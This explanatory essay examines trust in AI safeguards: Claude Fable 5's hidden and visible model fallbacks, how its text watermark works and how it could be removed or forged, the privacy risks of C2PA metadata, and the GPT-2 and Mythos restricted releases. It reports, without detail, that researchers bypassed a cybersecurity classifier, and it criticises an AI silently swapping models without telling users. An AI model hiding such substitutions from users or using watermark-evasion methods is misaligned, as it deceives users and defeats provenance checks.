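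Another objection was that researchers could not trust their measurements of the model. Disclosure only partly solved this. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations struggled to test Fable 5 even with visible fallbacks, because Anthropic's programming tool recorded a switch between models in a separate log and not in the answer. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was used on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% if Opus answered the ones it refused and 55.56% if refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Evaluators could at least publish both scores, whereas a hidden safeguard would have left them with one score and no way to know what it measured.

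Disclosure did not answer the objection about competition. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. On this view, the frontier still advances and one company gains power. Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the developers it slows down, and making the fallback visible gives outsiders no evidence of that. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips, but that reason applies to only some of the people affected.

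Some commentators thought the restriction itself was fair. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help its competitors, for safety or commercial reasons, but that hiding the refusal was the serious mistake. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### Complaints about the visible safeguards

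Users knew about the biology filter from the start, and many still disliked it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to Opus the day after the release but worked normally a day later. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

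Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months, including people with no interest in biology. It worried that treating a disease and causing one can require the same work. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen.

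To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

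Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter before loosening it. The export controls had followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the filter. When Fable 5 returned in July, a new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs to exploit them.

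Both percentages come from Anthropic, which did not publish the underlying counts. In August it described the biology figure as a fall in all biology fallbacks, but in September it described the same figure as a fall in false alarms on elementary questions. The two descriptions would match only if nearly every fallback had been a false alarm on an elementary question.

The errors hurt Anthropic's business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one founder's account, but it fits the simplest explanation for the complaints: people dislike losing a good answer to a harmless question, whether or not they are notified.

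### Later practice

The protest led Anthropic to change its hidden safeguard almost immediately, and the company said why, so the evidence of cause is stronger than for most of the changes to refusals. But visible fallbacks were already its normal practice for biology and cybersecurity, so the protest only removed an exception. The practice has continued with Claude Opus 5, which passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

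Anthropic has also been more open about measures aimed at competitors. With Fable 5.1, it announced that new API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's record of its reasoning. Doing so had been a common distillation technique. Anthropic explained which customers the change would affect and delayed it for existing accounts. The June protest may have encouraged this openness, but Anthropic would have needed to announce the change anyway because it would break some customers' software.

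OpenAI had put notices in Codex by April, so Fable 5 can't have prompted them. OpenAI's developer documentation, which now covers GPT-6 Cyber, describes what the company may do when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. This lets developers plan for an interruption, but a notice on the message would be more useful to someone chatting about a bereavement.

The effect on other companies is much harder to trace, because a developer makes no announcement when it decides against a hidden safeguard or keeps one secret. The public learned about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic chose to describe it. Another company could conclude from the reaction that it should notify users, or that it should leave any such description out of its system card.

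## Why is text watermarking taken for surveillance?

Two months after the dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic announced a text watermark, another measure that users could not see. A watermark doesn't make an answer worse, but it stays in the text when someone pastes it into an essay or a client's report, so people can easily suspect that the company is tracking where the text goes. Qué! asked in the subtitle of its Spanish news story *Claude estrena marca de agua obligatoria en todos sus textos* (2026) whether the mark was transparency or covert control.

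People who object to text watermarking may fear that the mark will identify them, or just that it will show a teacher or client that they used AI. How realistic each fear is depends on how the mark works.

### How the mark gets into the text

When two words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in the earlier example, a watermarking system chooses between them using a number computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The same key and words always produce the same number, so a detector with the key can recompute it at every point in a text and count how many word choices match. The main methods differ in how they use that number.

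*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which software uses the number to split the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's raw score for every green word, which multiplies that word's weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "grey" is green, "overcast" is red and each had a 50% chance, the chance of "grey" rises to 88%. But a red word that had a 99% chance still has a 93% chance, so the watermark builds up mostly where several words are plausible.

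To test a text, the detector counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, about half the words in unmarked text should be green too. For G green words in a text of T words, the test statistic is:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text with 130 green words out of 200 has 30 more than expected, which gives z = 4.2. In theory, unmarked text exceeds 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. A text with 13 green words out of 20 has the same proportion, but z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked 20-word texts have at least 13 green words. The 2023 paper also describes a stricter version that forbids red words. It needs only 16 words to reach z = 4, but it would often forbid the only correct word.

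*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test flags unmarked text somewhat more often than the theoretical error rate predicts.

The green-list method also distorts the model's word choices by making unlikely words more common. Suppose only two words are possible, and the model would use one of them 10% of the time. A δ of 2 raises that to about 17%, averaged over all the ways the two words could be assigned to the lists. A reader might notice the change if δ were large.

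The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already proposed a way around this in 2022, while working at OpenAI. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the software can leave the probabilities alone and replace only the source of randomness. If several words are equally likely, it picks the one that a keyed function scores highest. Over many contexts, it still picks each word equally often, and someone without the key sees nothing unusual.

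Google's SynthID-Text, on which Claude's watermark is based, follows the same principle but chooses each word through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with eight candidates. The software draws them using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A keyed function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. A second function decides the next round and a third decides the final. The detector averages the scores of the words in the text, which should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

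A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why some passages carry so little evidence. If two words are equally likely, half the draws produce the same word twice, so there is no choice to make and the winner's score averages 0.5. In the other half, the winner has the higher of two scores, which averages 0.75. The overall average is 0.625, and a text made up of such choices would need 256 words to reach z = 4. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, the average is only 0.505, and the text would need more than 160,000 words. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which provide much more evidence per word, though each round adds less than the one before.

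There is good evidence that the watermark leaves text quality unchanged. Google sent a random share of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and compared feedback on nearly 20 million responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, both in the watermark's favour and neither statistically significant. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes an informal quiz in which people had to pick the marked answer out of three. The average score over about 4,700 attempts was 3.44 out of 10, compared with 3.33 expected from guessing. Goedecke attributes the excess to people who chose the first answer every time, which would have scored 4. Dathathri and colleagues report one drawback, that answers to the same prompt become somewhat less varied.

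### Can the mark identify a person?

All these tests detect only whether somebody used a particular key. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key holds any information about the user, their organisation or their chats. If so, the mark is the same for every customer, and finding it narrows the search for an author only to Claude users.

A watermark with a payload can identify individual people. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 33 bits can number about 8.6 billion people, more than are alive. Image watermarks can hold far more. According to brand's *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026), one version of Google's image watermark carries 136 bits in a picture 512 pixels square. That would leave room for a 64-bit account number and 72 bits to correct errors. *SynthID-Image* (2025), the paper describing the system, measures how accurately a detector can read the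 payload after the image has been altered, for example by changing its colours. Google could therefore build a tracking system with this technique. The capacity doesn't show that it has, and users can't read the payload to check.

Text holds less information, but a company could identify its customers without any payload by giving each a different key and having the detector try every key. With a million customers and a threshold of 4, an unmarked text would match about 30 keys by chance, so the company would have to raise the threshold to about 6.5. At the 65% match rate in the earlier example, detection would then take about 470 words, the length of a long letter, instead of 180. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies marks of this general kind, designed to tell many users apart.

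The suspicion is therefore technically reasonable, and the main evidence against it in Claude's case is Anthropic's word. Outsiders can test some claims about a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, describes a method that varies the words just before a choice and looks for contexts that always suppress a particular word. But a model's ordinary preferences can produce the same pattern. Some watermarks also switch off when the same few words recur, which happens during the test. Even a successful test would show that a green-list mark was present but wouldn't identify whose key made it.

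A company that keeps its customers' chats doesn't need a watermark to trace text to them, because it can search its records. Aaronson considered using such a database instead of a watermark, but thought it would raise serious privacy concerns, because answering questions about one text could reveal how other people had used the model. Dathathri and colleagues make a similar objection to storing every conversation. Both watermark proposals were thus partly attempts to identify AI text with less surveillance.

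### Names in the metadata

Concern about surveillance is more reasonable for files than for text. When Claude produces an image, it attaches provenance metadata in the C2PA format, a signed note that anyone with a suitable program can read. Anthropic says its notes record only that Claude was involved. But camera makers and editing software also use C2PA, and other companies can put more in the note.

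*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by the video-focused human-rights group WITNESS, examines the dangers through seven imagined scenarios. One, quoted at length in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), concerns a documentary film-maker who doesn't use AI. She gives her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off. When she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, she sends the clip to a press-freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

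The scenario is hypothetical, but each step in it uses an existing feature. WITNESS also warns that a government could, without changing the standard, require journalists to register before their work can carry valid credentials. Viewers could be exposed too, because checking a file's credentials can leave a record of who checked it. WITNESS does not oppose labelling AI content. Techdirt notes that it generally supports transparency rules and was apparently involved in the EU process that produced the code of practice.

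The concern is also older than Claude's watermark. A presentation by WITNESS had already listed the loss of anonymity and the forced identification of journalists among C2PA's possible harms. The World Privacy Forum later reviewed ways of connecting the standard to commercial and government identity systems.

*Spymarks, not Watermarks*, an essay published in September 2026, six weeks after the Claude announcement, proposed a new word to keep attention on the privacy concern. It defines a spymark as a hidden signal that makes people's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. Ordinary metadata doesn't count, because users can inspect and delete it. But how well a mark is hidden is a poor guide to whether it identifies anyone. By this definition, the note that exposed the film-maker would not be a spymark, although it carried her name. Claude's text watermark is hidden and hard to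 delete, but it names nobody and Anthropic announced it.

The essay's main example is Google's SynthID, so its criticism extends well beyond the company whose watermark had just caused a dispute. We would expect this if the dispute had given the technique a bad name. But the argument relies on image payloads and older tracking marks, which the author could have written about even if no one had criticized Claude.

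### Printers and plagiarism detectors

Among older marks, the word "spymark" best fits the pattern of tiny dots that many colour printers have added to each page since the 1980s. The dots record the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Researchers working with the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one such pattern in 2005. The printers added this identifying information without notifying their owners, so anyone who knows about the dots has some reason to distrust an invisible mark in a chatbot's text.

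We don't know how many of Claude's subscribers had the dots in mind. The comparison appears in a persuasive essay written after the protest. The essay shows that critics could cite the precedent, but not that it influenced them.

AI detectors are a more likely influence, because so many students and teachers have encountered them. These detectors look for patterns common in machine-written text, such as frequent use of certain phrases, rather than using a key to detect a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that false-positive rates may be higher for some groups, such as non-native speakers. A person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's can be flagged repeatedly.

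OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that, in the company's own tests, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades based on its answers, although ChatGPT cannot reliably identify its own writing. The university later cleared several of the students, though one admitted to using ChatGPT in the course.

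Watermark tests can produce far fewer false accusations than AI-text detectors. If a university checked 30,000 honest essays, a detector with a 9% error rate would wrongly flag 2,700 students, while a watermark test with a threshold of 4 should flag about one. The watermark's error rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold, and Anthropic's explanation and help page don't give one. But the public has had years of experience with bad detectors and very little with watermarks, and the two appear to serve the same purpose. Someone falsely accused because of a detector is unlikely to be reassured by a watermark's lower error rate.

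### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI's decision came before any public use of a text watermark. By Aaronson's 2022 lecture, an OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype that needed only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson hoped it would come out with future GPT models. An audience member asked for a delay until May 2026 so they could graduate first.

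In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In its survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The figures come from internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Willison (2024).

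The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the general public would benefit from knowing which texts a machine wrote, while ChatGPT's users would be exposed. The 30% figure also depends on a rival leaving its text unmarked. Willison points out that someone determined to cheat could switch to an unmarked model, so a company that watermarked alone would lose customers without stopping much cheating. Companies would have this commercial reason not to watermark even if everybody trusted the watermark.

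OpenAI also had doubts about who should be allowed to check for the mark. Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that the simplest plan was a website where anyone could paste in a text, but that the company was wary because attackers could use it to keep editing and retesting a text until the mark disappeared.

The survey's date complicates the idea that first uses shape trust. Most of ChatGPT's users already expected false accusations in April 2023, more than a year before Gemini's text carried a watermark and more than three years before Claude's did, so watermarks can't have caused that expectation. The early AI detectors could have, although the survey came before the Texas case, and people may also have worked out the danger for themselves. If a first use damaged trust in watermarking, it was the first use of detectors, a different technique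 with the same purpose.

### Google and Anthropic

Google began watermarking text in May 2024, after testing the watermark on live traffic. The test could measure whether people liked the answers but not whether they minded the watermark, because users who gave a marked answer a thumbs-down couldn't see the mark. Google later published the method in *Nature*, but public awareness stayed low.

Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plan on a help page on 10 August 2026, and posts about cancelled subscriptions began the same day. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews by *Business Insider*, has the most detailed account of a customer's reasons. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a subscription that starts at $100 a month. Villarroya used Claude mainly for programming, but also for research and revision, and worried that the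 mark would remain in original work that Claude had only translated or spell-checked. That could cause trouble in academic and professional settings with strict rules on AI.

Other subscribers made less specific complaints. Loupia (2026), in *Claude se met à marquer les textes de ses utilisateurs*, reported that several Max subscribers had called the mark intrusive. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* quoted one subscriber who asked why a person outside the EU should have their paid work watermarked. Gizmodo also suspected that the cancellations were a blip, since people regularly announce on X that they are leaving an AI company, and some who did so that week also cited an unrelated news story. Anthropic had about 300,000 business customers a year earlier, so dozens of posts are consistent with its report that cancellations had not risen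 overall.

Nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users had said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Claude's users were in roughly that position in August 2026, and the predicted mass departure apparently did not happen. But some may have used Claude less without cancelling, and Anthropic has published no figures on reduced use.

### What was different in 2026

The order in which Anthropic released information may explain the contrast with Gemini better than secrecy does, since both companies announced their watermarks. The November version of Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, explains that the mark travels with copied text and may survive some editing, but does not mention whether it identifies the user. Anthropic answered that question in a longer explanation published on 14 August, four days after the first announcement. If the original page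 also left this out, people worried about tracking had four days to guess at the answer.

Claude's users also had no choice, because the mark applies to all text from supported models in every country where Anthropic offers them. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, doubted that such a capable company could not limit the mark to Europe, as many websites do with other local rules. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also wondered why it was not limited, since a watermark needs no retraining and could in principle be switched on for only some users. A reader replied that EU law covers companies that offer a model there, and that text written elsewhere may still end up in Europe. However, a lack of choice can only annoy people who know about it, and few of Gemini's users seem to have known.

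Being caught using AI had also become riskier in the two years since 2024, so a hidden mark in a chatbot's answer had more consequences for the person who copied it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, the newsletter service Substack had recently built in an AI detector, and LinkedIn was testing a button for reporting posts that seemed like "AI slop". Masnick described a large group of people hostile to any use of AI, and he feared that the watermark would give them a new way to accuse others.

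Anthropic's customers were also unusual. Fortune (2026) described many new users that spring, drawn first by Claude's programming tool, and the company was already facing complaints about transparency. Programmers and consultants sell what they produce, so a mark in their work affects their relations with clients. Others had come for political reasons. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are flocking to Claude then realizing they can’t use it* reported that many people left ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, while Anthropic kept its restrictions on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. People who chose Anthropic for that reason might be especially sensitive to an invisible mark. No survey has tested this, and the customers whose reasons were reported in detail talked about their work.

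The people interviewed mostly feared exposure, which counts against calling their reaction a fear of surveillance in the usual sense. They expected a client, employer or university that already knew their identity to learn that they had used Claude. Anthropic's assurance that the mark contains no personal information does not address this fear. Even an independent audit proving it would not help, because the only fact the mark carries, that Claude was used, is the one they want to keep private.

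Some of the people upset by text watermarking were presumably hiding something they had promised not to do, and Masnick has no sympathy for those upset that they can no longer cheat. But Masnick is concerned about people with a good reason to use AI, including non-native speakers and some disabled people. A detected mark shows only that Claude was involved, so it does not distinguish someone who dictated an essay and had Claude tidy it up from someone who typed a one-line request.

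Anthropic says that light editing leaves little trace, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose Claude proofreads 1,000 words and changes 30 of them. If 65% of the changed words match the key and half of the rest do, z is only about 0.3, too low for any sensible detector to flag. If Claude translates the same 1,000 words, it chooses all of them and z is about 9.5, an unmistakable mark even though every idea in the text came from the author. So Villarroya's fear was probably exaggerated for spell-checking and justified for translation. Masnick adds that the EU code does not require marks on text that a model has merely cleaned up or translated, and that Anthropic marks it anyway because separating it from other output would be complicated.

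For these users, then, the technique's own effects explain much of the distrust, and calling it "surveillance" adds little. But those effects don't easily explain why Gemini met less distrust, since its text had exposed its users in the same way for two years. The difference is probably that hardly anyone knew about the watermark. People also had little reason to worry about a mark that nobody around them was checking for.

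### Who can check for the mark

In its August explanation, Anthropic promised that it would soon offer a way to check text. By November it had a detector in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, civil-society groups and businesses that had to check their own output could apply. Anyone can use a free tool to test a file for Claude's metadata, but most people cannot test text for the watermark, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

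There are sound technical reasons to keep a watermark detector private. Dathathri and colleagues list attacks in which people remove a watermark or learn enough about it to forge one, and an open detector would make both easier. Forgery is more worrying for someone facing an accusation, because it could put Claude's mark in a text that Claude had no part in writing.

Restricting who can run the test is still unfair. A university can apply for access to test a student's essay, but the student has no obvious way to test it before handing it in, or to challenge the result. The complaint of surveillance has some force here, even though the watermark doesn't identify anyone, because institutions can examine individuals with a tool that individuals can't use. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

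Checking for a text watermark raises its own privacy problem, because the test requires a key and whoever wants to test a document has to send it to the company that holds the key. A journalist with a leaked memo might reasonably refuse to do that. C2PA metadata avoids this problem in principle, because a program on the journalist's own computer can read it. A test that anyone could run on their own computer would solve the problem for text too, but Aaronson warned in 2022 that publishing the means of checking might also make a watermark easier to understand and remove.

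Other companies have adopted watermarks for pictures and sound more readily than for text. Subscription Insider reported in August that OpenAI was using SynthID, a watermark made by its direct competitor Google, for supported images and audio. OpenAI's published plans for meeting the EU rules said much less about text. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to bring their older models into line, so the effect on the rest of the industry should become visible over the next few months. If each company's users protest when they hear of a text watermark, the technique itself is probably to blame, but if only Claude's users did, the cause is how Anthropic introduced it or who its customers were.

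Privacy work is most advanced for metadata. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes several ways to sign a file without revealing the signer, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer documents human-rights abuses for a news agency. The signature should prove that the picture came from someone at the agency, but the agency should not be able to tell which photographer took it, so that no government can force it to reveal the name.

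## Did holding back GPT-2 in 2019 make later warnings harder to believe?

A developer worried about misuse can withhold a model or give it only to chosen partners, whereas filters, refusals and watermarks act on a model that the public can already use. The best-known early case of this safeguard, called restricted release, is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI partly withheld in 2019. Critics have since cited that decision as a false alarm, which makes it a useful test of whether a safeguard's first use can damage trust in later warnings.

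### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that people need to run the model. OpenAI published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse.

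OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would at first and that researchers would use the time to discuss the risks. The description of the model as "too dangerous to release" came from headlines such as *Wired*'s "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", not from OpenAI. But OpenAI had encouraged the coverage by briefing selected journalists in advance under an embargo, according to The Next Web.

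The plan to release the model in stages came three months later, and MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of OpenAI's original position.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that some people there had discussed misusing GPT-2 but had little technical skill and showed no sign of building anything. Solaiman and colleagues attributed these discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention that followed the announcement.

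When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the half-sized version that was already public. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output.

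### Caution, publicity or a threat to open science

Many machine-learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt from the start. In tweets from that week collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its work, and Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI". Zachary Lipton, in a post reproduced by Zeus News, accepted that the concern might be sincere. But he thought that dozens of labs could have done the same work within a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved nothing. He also complained that OpenAI had a history of using its blog to win press coverage for immature research. The distrust began before anyone could know whether the warning was false, and some of it came from the company's existing reputation.

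Others worried more about open science. In an essay in The Gradient urging OpenAI to publish the model, Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that society has to restrict access to nuclear material because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but that fakes lose much of their power once people know they exist, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the custom of sharing code, which lets researchers check each other's claims. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

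The decision was more popular among people who worked on AI policy, who welcomed an attempt to develop rules for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described their reactions as largely positive.

Jeremy Howard, who would object to Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard seven years later, could not decide in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back. He estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which would give everyone a couple of months to prepare, and he thought that time was valuable. But the cost would not stop a foreign government with a disinformation budget, and it would stop small organisations that might have helped to build defences.

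Other groups did reproduce the model, though not as easily as Lipton had suggested. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and two master's students at Brown University published their version that month. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, as he admitted in *Addendum*, scoring 43.79 against 18.67 on a test of predicting text where lower is better.

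### What the absence of harm can prove

The first nine months after GPT-2's announcement are poor evidence that OpenAI's caution was foolish, because it was still withholding the full model. People often draw that conclusion from the lack of a visible disaster. Suppose someone thought in February 2019 that GPT-2 had a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous and that, if it was, there was a 20% chance of visible harm while OpenAI held it back, through copies or the smaller versions. Seeing no harm should then lower their estimate of the danger only to about 8%.

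The period after November is much better evidence. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of causing visible harm once anyone could download it, seeing no harm should lower the same 10% estimate to about 1%. So it is now reasonable to believe that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. But this doesn't make the original estimate unreasonable, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The public had also been warned for nine months by the time the full model came out. And some misuse may have gone unseen. Solaiman and colleagues could not monitor governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

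Misuse did appear with GPT-3, the next model, but not quite as OpenAI had expected. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing it. Many were doing things OpenAI had not foreseen or had thought would be rare, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, rather than running political influence campaigns. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, who later compared withholding GPT-2 to a problem investors face, since they can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. By then, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

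A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably prove false. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues this with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology is improving exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm will respond too late.

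These arguments hold only if people keep listening. If each false alarm made 5% of the remaining listeners stop paying attention, more than half would have stopped after 14, and the case for tolerating 99 false alarms would no longer hold. The harm from holding back GPT-2 therefore depends largely on how many people later dismissed a warning because of it.

### From withheld weights to paid access

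At first, other developers copied OpenAI. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the researchers behind GROVER, a model that wrote fake news, held back some of their larger language models. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, held a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary company deciding whether to publish its research (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley). Two years later the Partnership issued six recommendations for responsible publication and cited GPT-2's staged release as a pilot.

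Much of this debate borrowed from computer security, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). In that field, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before the public, so the maker has time to fix it. The comparison is imperfect because no patch can stop readers from believing fake news. Researchers also disagreed about whether new rules were needed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found more support for reviewing risky work before publication among those who knew more about AI safety and gave it higher priority.

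In June 2020 OpenAI found a more durable solution by letting customers use GPT-3 through an interface while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could then monitor customers, limit their use, charge them and cut them off. This arrangement made AI Dungeon dependent on OpenAI's rules. Releasing weights in stages remained riskier. Stability AI tried to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

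The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that gradual release did not catch on and that companies instead chose to test their models, add safeguards and then release them. That is true of access, but most leading American companies still keep the weights of their best models private. The mockery of GPT-2's delayed release in 2019 didn't prevent this, perhaps because selling access is also profitable.

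In a March 2025 post, OpenAI itself treated its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an outdated way of thinking about safety. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He saw the staged release as an early version of the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommended.

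### The reception of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It instead gave access to eleven large partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* called this the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2.

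Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI's showpiece was a story about unicorns, which Zhang pointed out had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In one test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, although the systems it attacked had almost no defences.

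Banks and regulators took the warning seriously. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified. No official in either The Decoder's or Scientific American's account mentioned GPT-2 as a reason for doubt. Some security experts thought the alarm was exaggerated, but for other reasons. Peter Swire of Georgia Tech called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said many of his colleagues had expected a model like this. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, thought it was a big deal but not a catastrophe.

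Some commentators did cite GPT-2. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, in June, Marcus summed up the pattern in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release." He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all signed OpenAI's announcement in 2019 and now worked at Anthropic. His complaint is about the same people doing the same thing twice, so it isn't clearly a case of distrust spreading from one company to another. He had already made a technical case against the alarm in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, so GPT-2 probably reinforced his doubts rather than causing them. Anthropic had said in April that it planned a wider release once it had developed safeguards, so the June release doesn't show that the original warning was insincere.

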